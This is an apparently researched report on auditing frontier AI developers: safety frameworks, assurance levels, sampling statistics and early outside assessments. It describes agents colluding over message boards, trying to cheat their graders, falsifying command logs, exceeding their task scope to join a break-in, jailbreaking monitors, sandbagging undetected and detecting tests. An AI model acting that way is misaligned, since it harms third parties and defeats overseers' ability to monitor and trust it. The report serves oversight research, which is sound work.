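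Google DeepMind's threshold gives an auditor even less to work with, since the company decides what counts as "severe scale". The company also requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. For its own staff, it relies on ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April version as an improvement but its section on governance as thin. The public text does not identify who must approve a release, so an auditor could not use it to check whether the right person had done so.

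The allowances for rivals would also be hard to audit. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but an auditor inside OpenAI could not confirm that the company had met them without knowing how well the rival protects its models.

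### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. If a model crossed a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

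Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In return, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report with its assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it will grade in public but does not treat as "hard commitments".

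To see what the change means for an auditor, suppose Anthropic trains a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. The company's security would stop criminals from stealing the model, but it would not stop the intelligence service of a large state. Two rivals are close behind and no better protected. In a published report, Anthropic admits the danger of theft and argues that stopping would only give the rivals the lead. Its board approves, as does its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of its directors, and training continues.

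This conduct would fail an audit against version 2.2, in which Anthropic promised at least enough security to resist theft by states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, and promised to restrict further scaling if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. It could pass under version 3.0, which makes security against states a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, and a Risk Report that an outside expert reviews. An auditor who found all of this in place would have to report that Anthropic had kept its word, even though the model would be just as easy to steal.

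The failure under the old text is less certain than it looks, because the pledge had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The main difference for an auditor is therefore that Anthropic used to owe strong safeguards unless it could justify an exception, and now owes a delay only in limited cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

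The same rewrite removed another threshold. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this one, but added that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like", according to the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026). An auditor could reasonably have asked whether Anthropic had still shown that the model was below the threshold.

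That timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the rule to escape it. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. But an auditor cannot stop a developer that controls the standard from removing a requirement just as it begins to matter.

The policy has kept changing. In July, Anthropic clarified that research sped up greatly by AI tools, but slowed enough by other causes to keep overall progress level, would not count as the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses its current threshold. An auditor of Anthropic's conduct during 2026 would have to judge each decision by the version of the policy in force that day, and there were at least six, from 2.2 to 3.4. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

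### Four routes to a common standard

The most complete common text so far is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security covers the most powerful models. Signatories must write a framework that deals with four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. They must define levels of risk in advance, justify which they accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

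The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for these dangers, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip this external testing if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model so that they can keep looking for problems. The exception for a failed search is practical while there are few evaluators, but developers could come to rely on it by offering terms that good evaluators turn down.

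These rules would fill the gap on cyber attacks in Anthropic's policy, and they have made developers write down how their practices fit European law, as OpenAI did in May. Williams and Freund also find that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match the reports the Code requires. But the Code does not set an outcome standard. Each signatory still proposes its own level of acceptable risk, so how demanding the Code is will depend on what the AI Office accepts. Under the Act's timetable, the office's power to enforce these duties began in August 2026.

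The American testing centre CAISI was the obvious body to write a US standard. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, circulated two drafts of guidelines on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models, the second in January 2025. The guidelines were voluntary and set no pass mark. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, so developers and auditors cannot use its newer results to learn what it considers good practice.

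The industry has its own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports on topics such as capability tests and safety framework design. Google DeepMind lists those reports among the influences on its framework, and OpenAI draws on feedback from the Forum when it decides which dangers to track. The reports help developers use the same vocabulary but do not oblige them to adopt any threshold, and the members' frameworks still differ widely on cyber attacks.

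Ball expects the audits themselves to produce a standard. In Hyperdimensional, he predicts that verifiers working deep inside several labs will quickly learn what good practice looks like, and that after a few years they or a government agency could write the definitive standards. He also assumes that the labs keep more detailed and candid private versions of their frameworks, which would give verifiers more to check than the public texts do. The United States has not yet licensed any verifiers, so this route has produced nothing so far. Ball also does not discuss the obstacle of confidentiality. A verifier that must keep each client's methods secret may find it hard to publish what it learned, or to recommend one lab's best safeguard to its competitors.

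Frameworks have already converged somewhat without audits. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. But companies can also copy each other's exceptions. All three leading developers now make some allowance for what their rivals do, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

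### Premature standards and empty certificates

Williams and Freund argue that the industry should not settle too early on one approach, and Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. The company found that this schedule pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It had also promised tests with a fixed safety margin, calculated from the computing power used in training, but found that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, developers might still be producing rushed tests and unreliable margins.

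An audit against the letter of such rules can also draw attention to the wrong failures. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. An auditor working from a checklist would record two breaches, but the second deserves far more of the auditor's time.

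These examples all concern how to measure danger and how often. But Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause mainly because competitors had not made the same promise, although Karnofsky also argues that some of the strongest security on RAND's scale is not yet achievable. The fear of locking in bad methods is therefore a good reason to let experts revise tests every few months, but a much weaker reason to let each developer decide whether dangerous results have any consequences.

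The opposing claim, that audits without a standard certify little, is strongest for cyber attacks. If all three developers passed an audit against the frameworks in the table, a hospital or a bank might take their certificates to mean the same thing. But OpenAI's would mean that the company had applied its thresholds and halted development where it had promised to. Google DeepMind's would mean that someone had found the remaining risk acceptable, and Anthropic's would provide no information about cyber attacks.

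Even so, such audits would catch some important things. Today the public usually learns of a broken promise only if the developer admits it, as Anthropic did with its late tests. An auditor could report lapses that a company kept quiet, as well as every exception it used. The auditor could also compare the company's conduct with the framework in force at the start of the year, so the company could not hide a failure by rewriting the rule. In the hypothetical case of the stolen model, that comparison would have exposed the change, whereas an audit against the latest version alone would have found no violation.

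A first common standard could go further without writing any test into law. It could list the dangers that every framework must cover and require each developer to state in advance what result would make it stop and to name the person who may grant an exception. The European Code already does much of this. A duty to stop is harder to obtain because, by Anthropic's reasoning, a developer will accept one only if its rivals have the same duty, and an auditor cannot impose it on them.

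## How an audit of a frontier developer would work

Frontier developers increasingly use AI agents internally to write code, run experiments and test other models. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself using tools such as a code editor or web browser, and a run is one such task from start to finish. Suppose a developer claims that "fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal agent runs exceed their authorised scope". Outsiders cannot check this without the developer's help, because only the developer has the logs and knows what it allowed each agent to do.

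The most developed plan for checking such claims is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper AVERI led in January 2026. Under the plan, auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information" about the company's systems and practices. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the plan's scope the most expansive in the literature. AVERI does not aim to be the auditor itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits.

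### From the claim to the follow-up

The auditor would start by turning the claim into something that evidence could contradict. The wording would come from the developer's safety framework, the reports it publishes with its models and its internal risk assessments. The auditor and the company's safety staff would then agree on what counts as a run, which document defines an agent's authorised scope, which months the claim covers, and whether an agent fails if it opens a folder it did not need. If they settled these questions after seeing the results, the company could argue that each unfavourable case should not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results.

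The auditor then sets the scope. The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. A narrow scope can make a true finding misleading, which the paper calls an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the agents that programmers use but miss a research model with wider permissions, or test a configuration that an engineer changes the next day. To check the agent claim, the auditor would need a list of every team that runs agents, and records of computing use to find any teams missing from the list.

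Next, the lead auditor, the company's lawyers and its security staff would sign an access agreement covering what the auditor may open, how to store it, what the auditor may publish and who settles disputes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that assessors get the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and that the company give a reason for every refusal. If the company refuses access without good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

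To gather evidence on internal agents, the auditor would read logs, incident reports and the rules for granting permissions. The auditor would also need to see systems such as sandboxes and monitors at work. Sandboxes are closed environments meant to contain an agent. Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that watch agents and flag suspicious behaviour. Interviewees would include the engineers who built the monitors, the staff who review the flags and the managers who approve exceptions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

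The auditor then tests the evidence. This can mean repeating some of the company's tests, instructing an agent to try to escape from its sandbox, and confirming that the system under test is the one the company uses. The auditor should also compare records from different systems, because an agent's log might show no internet access while the network's records show a connection.

In the report, the auditor states the scope of the audit, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor keeps a record of the company's objections. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary. A useful conclusion on the claim about agents might be that the auditor drew 30,000 runs at random from the logs for March to May, found none that went outside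 their authorised scope, and did not examine the research division, which keeps separate logs.

Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be accountable for the company's response to the audit. The company would publish a plan showing which recommendations it will adopt, then report its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The auditor should also test the fixes, since a new monitor can have new gaps.

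### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Each grade, called an AI Assurance Level (AAL), depends on how long the auditor spends, how much they can see and how much they take on trust. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates. An API is a connection that lets outside software use a model.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Conclusion it permits | What could still be wrong |
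|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | These tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in this system | The company's statements, which the auditor largely trusts; other systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
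| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; surprise inspections; tests of the hardware | The company complied, even if it was trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

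At AAL-1, an auditor checking the agent claim could ask how the company arrived at its figure of 1 in 10,000 and look for contradictions in its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor could draw a sample of runs and check them independently. At AAL-3, the auditor could also find out whether the company had left runs out of the logs. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company had falsified the logs.

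AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mainly detect mistakes and carelessness. Detecting deliberate deception requires evidence that the company cannot easily control. One method is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing, so a secret training run would leave some computing power unexplained. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of publication. It estimates that AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers and others began investing soon. In the meantime, it recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

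Even AAL-2 requires more than AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's existing voluntary standard for evaluators. AEF-1 sets conditions for independence, transparency and access to AI systems, data and documents. According to *Comprehension Audits*, it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and safety cases

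In a capability evaluation, testers give a model questions or tasks, such as AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, to find out what it can do. An evaluation could show that an agent can break out of a sandbox, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work or whether anyone would notice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about any other setting from such results.

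In a red-team exercise, people try to defeat a safeguard, as testers did when they looked for jailbreaks in Fable 5 before its launch. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure is harder to interpret because it depends on the attackers' skill and time. Red-teamers also choose the most promising attacks, so their success rate does not estimate how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary use.

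A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write them. The author breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence that a reader can check. A developer might argue that its internal agents cannot cause serious harm because they have only the permissions they need, monitors catch agents that overstep, and staff respond in time. The evidence for these claims would be permission records, tests of the monitors and response times in past incidents.

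An auditor has to check both the developer's evidence and its reasoning. Suppose that, in separate tests, permissions stop 90% of harmful actions and monitors catch 90%. Only 1% would get through both if the two safeguards failed independently. But if the same stolen password lets an agent widen its permissions and switch off its monitor, as much as 10% could get through, even though both test results were correct. An auditor could also find that the developer left out a danger, such as several agents working together.

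The developer normally writes the safety case and will tend to include the arguments it finds convincing. At AAL-2, an independent auditor would verify most or all of the safety case. The auditor would get some of the evidence from evaluations and red-team exercises, and would use interviews and records to check whether the company works as the safety case describes.

### How many runs the auditor must check

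Suppose the true rate of failures were exactly 1 in 10,000. The chance that a randomly chosen run stayed within its scope would be 0.9999, and the chance that *n* such runs all did would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample so large that a clean result would happen by luck at most 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

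The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a single failure. A much smaller clean sample is weak evidence, because if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, an auditor who checked 1,000 runs would find no failures about 90% of the time, and one who checked 10,000 would still find none 37% of the time. The required number stays about the same whether the company has one million runs or one billion.

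This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 looks like 1 in 20,000, and the auditor needs about 60,000 runs. An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an idea of realistic catch rates. Charnock and colleagues report that monitors caught 52% of cases on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. At those rates, the auditor would need about 57,600 runs without access and 37,400 with it, so letting reviewers read the reasoning could save about 20,000 runs.

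An honest developer can also fail the test. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the claim would be correct, but a sample of 30,000 runs would still contain at least one failure 78% of the time. One failure does not refute the claim, but an auditor who wanted to allow for one would need about 47,400 runs to reach the same confidence. The auditor has to set the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before seeing any results, because adding runs until the result looks good would reduce the confidence below 95%.

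### How a clean sample can mislead

The calculation requires a random sample of all runs, but the auditor can only sample the runs that the company logged. Outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI's agents estimated that resets and early terminations had left about 10% of the agents' activity out of the transcripts. Suppose a company has one million runs and no logs for 100,000 of them. If 1 in 1,000 of the missing runs exceeded its scope, that would be 100 failures, enough to make the claim false even if no logged run exceeded its scope. Runs that crash or stop early may also be the ones in which something went wrong.

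Logs can also be false. In the same incident, agents learned to falsify the record of their commands, and Charnock and colleagues report that such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A reviewer who relied only on the transcript could miss the falsification, however carefully they read it.

A low failure rate can also hide a disaster. Suppose 500 of a company's agents take part in one break-in during a quarter with 10 million runs. If nothing else goes wrong, the failure rate is 1 in 20,000 and the claim is true. A random sample of 30,000 runs would have a 22% chance of missing all 500 agents. The failure rate also counts an agent that opened the wrong folder the same as one that copied the model's weights. An auditor should ask for separate claims about the runs that could do the most damage, such as those with access to the weights, and check every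 such run if there are few enough.

A model that can detect tests causes a different problem, because its behaviour in an audit may not match its behaviour in ordinary use. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers built that software on purpose, but a model might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If agents exceed their scope in 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs but never in tests they detect, running more of those tests only makes the auditor more confident in an estimate that is too low.

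The evidence that models adapt to their audience is still modest. In August the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models reasoned longer and answered more cautiously when the person was from an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer do this and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

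Chiodo concludes that auditors must observe a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Logs of ordinary work come closer to meeting this condition than staged tests, though agents may detect that the company monitors them. Steinhardt objects that random sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Sampling can estimate the rate of a known kind of failure, but an auditor needs red-teaming to look for failures that have not happened yet.

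### Using AI to read the records

A person who spent ten minutes on each run would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to read 30,000 runs. Auditors will therefore have AI models do much of the reading. The investigators of the OpenAI incident, from METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Charnock and colleagues report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that this cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. That amount is within AVERI's estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so the estimates for larger audits may be too low.

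An auditor can measure an AI reader's reliability by hiding known failures among the records. If the reader finds 160 of 200 planted failures, its catch rate is about 80%, with a plausible range of 74% to 85%. A cautious auditor would assume 74% and sample about 40,500 runs. If the reader also wrongly flagged 1% of those runs, people would have to check about 400 false alarms. But real failures may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if the agent tried to hide them.

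An agent can fool an AI model that reads the records by writing text that jailbreaks it. METR did this to Anthropic's monitors with basic methods, even after warning the monitor about the attack. An auditor should also avoid relying only on a model from the company under audit, since that model may share the blind spots of the agents whose work it reads.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

A developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods. Remote access puts them at risk, because a thief who steals an auditor's password could use it from anywhere. Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors can safely see more if they work in the developer's offices, on company computers and in secure rooms, with staff checking what they take out. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and might have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. Companies planning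 a merger already use similar "clean rooms" to show each other sensitive information. Working on site also creates risks, since auditors may overhear conversations unrelated to the audit.

The auditor, in turn, has to keep the test questions from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that the company cannot observe, and suggests adding canary data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had been trained on the test.

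Some technical methods could protect both sides. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer in which an auditor can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a mathematical statement about its data without revealing the data. For example, it might prove that a program found no violations in a particular set of logs, but not that the logs were complete. Zero-knowledge proofs also still need too much computing power to be practical on a large scale.

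Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, investigated how much an auditor needs to see. They trained small AI models to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model's inner workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. More queries and larger auditing models helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Deep access was decisive in finding out whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another. Seeing one internal layer was important for detecting lies by four large language models, but seeing more layers added little. More access did not always help in detecting kinds of lies that the auditing model had not trained on.

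These results suggest that a developer could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead of deeper access to its model. But this trade works worst when the auditor suspects manipulation. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-off may not apply to a frontier model.

Developers and auditors also disagree about what the public may read. When Amodei offered in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, he reserved the company's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their reports, but ruled out removing findings because they were unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving such a right in its first proposal had "already lost the game in terms of safety". But attackers could learn from an unredacted report how to get past a monitor. Charnock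 and colleagues offer a workable compromise, in which the developer may remove only narrowly defined information and the auditor tells readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

### How long a conclusion stays valid

The agent claim depends on a particular model with particular tools, permissions and monitors. If the company replaces the model in June, a sample of runs from May is weak evidence about July. If the company updates its agents every six weeks, an auditor who checks 5,000 runs a week would reach 30,000 just as the next version arrived.

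*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and start an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts, such as the configuration of a model in use. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and the safety settings, and the auditor would downgrade the certificate if any of these conditions changed materially. Security certificates in other industries already work similarly.

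Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. Financial auditors have established thresholds for this, but AI auditors do not. If every small update cancelled a certificate, no certificate would last, but a small update can switch off a safety filter. For the agent claim, an auditor could require a new sample whenever the company changed the model, gave agents new permissions or altered the monitors, and accept other updates without one.

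Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Few organisations are qualified to do this, and those that are would have to drop other work.

### Whether the methods can keep pace

AVERI is optimistic because other industries have solved similar problems. Companies already open their books to financial auditors and their computer systems to hired hackers under strict terms. Much of an AI audit also concerns people and procedures, such as who approved a release, and these change more slowly than models. As models improve, they should also get better at reading logs and checking records.

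The sceptics' main concern is how to judge the way the systems themselves will behave. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A group of agents has more sources of variation than a single model, and in her words, "It's a mess." Chiodo adds that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which is hard to arrange when qualified people are scarce. Governments have also not settled what an adequate audit is. California asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set audit standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

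Newer models may also make written reasoning, one of the auditor's best sources of evidence, less useful. The monitors in METR's experiment did much better when they could read an agent's reasoning. But Charnock and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling the reasoning it does write. When OpenAI prompted Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so in ways that monitors built to detect underperformance missed. If this lowered reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 20%, the auditor would need about 150,000 runs instead of 37,400.

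Auditors are therefore more likely to keep up when checking what a company did than when predicting what its next model will do. So far, they are behind AVERI's schedule even on checking what companies did. In its paper, AVERI expected AAL-2 audits, which take months, to become practical by the middle of 2026 if developers and auditors invested in them. Of the first two outside assessments inside frontier developers that year, one lasted three weeks and the other six days.

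## What the first outside assessments inside the companies have shown

The six-day assessment investigated the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to find out what the company's agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and describe at unusual length what they could not check.

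### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the attack is impossible in 30% to 40% of the tasks. Many agents given an impossible task tried to cheat the software that scored them.

OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave messages there. From 8 to 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to cheat. OpenAI had not set up the scoring software to read the records of the agents' work and disqualify cheats, but the agents believed that it would, so they looked for ways to falsify those records.

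On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring software worked. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused. Some agents had earlier risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which testing one agent at a time would not have revealed.

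### What the investigators could see in six days

OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July. The researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice in August and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The larger set overlapped with the first but was much more useful, because transcripts chosen for signs of an intrusion cannot show how many agents saw the messages and stayed out of the attack.

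The team then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An auditor could use the same method wherever a company keeps two separate records of the same events.

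The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI employees in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The day before the investigation began, METR had described what a thorough one would need, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The team got most of the records and some interviews, but its remit did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

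OpenAI and the team had agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The team agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned repairs. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI released its own findings on the same day, 26 August. The outside team had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check them.

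The outside report also did not examine whether the break-in was part of a pattern, although it notes OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

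### Errors and omissions in the report

AI agents running on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the team's analysis. One of them left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a deceptive act by one of the intruders without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors, some only after a while, and expected that others remained. They also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled them, since other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

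Greenblatt wrote afterwards that he lacked good ways of understanding what many AI agents are doing together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him and concludes that the result was not exactly a complete study. That conclusion is fair, but some findings are more uncertain than others. Investigators can count the messages and agents again from the original records, but the account of the agents' motives depends more on excerpts and summaries that other AI agents chose.

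OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It let the team publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than a hundred. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text.

The investigators also disclosed that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Redactions would not reveal this influence. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, or a law to require it.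 Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite them again.

### The flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system

The assessment ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

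OpenAI said that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, and that it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting the ones it uses in practice. The findings are good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find flaws a developer has missed. The evidence that the company fixed them is weaker, because METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it removed on their own, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the other vulnerabilities were. Some secrecy is reasonable for flaws that an agent or an attacker could exploit, but there is less reason for it once the company has fixed them.

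### What METR learned about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic has produced a different kind of finding, about the accuracy of the company's public reports. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording and to the reasoning built on it, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. METR's criticism probably changed Anthropic's published argument, which is easier to change than the company's conduct.

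METR then carried out a longer assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews and internal data to study how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The data included test scores for three models that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, had finished training since July and that nobody outside the company could use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, also with much uncertainty.

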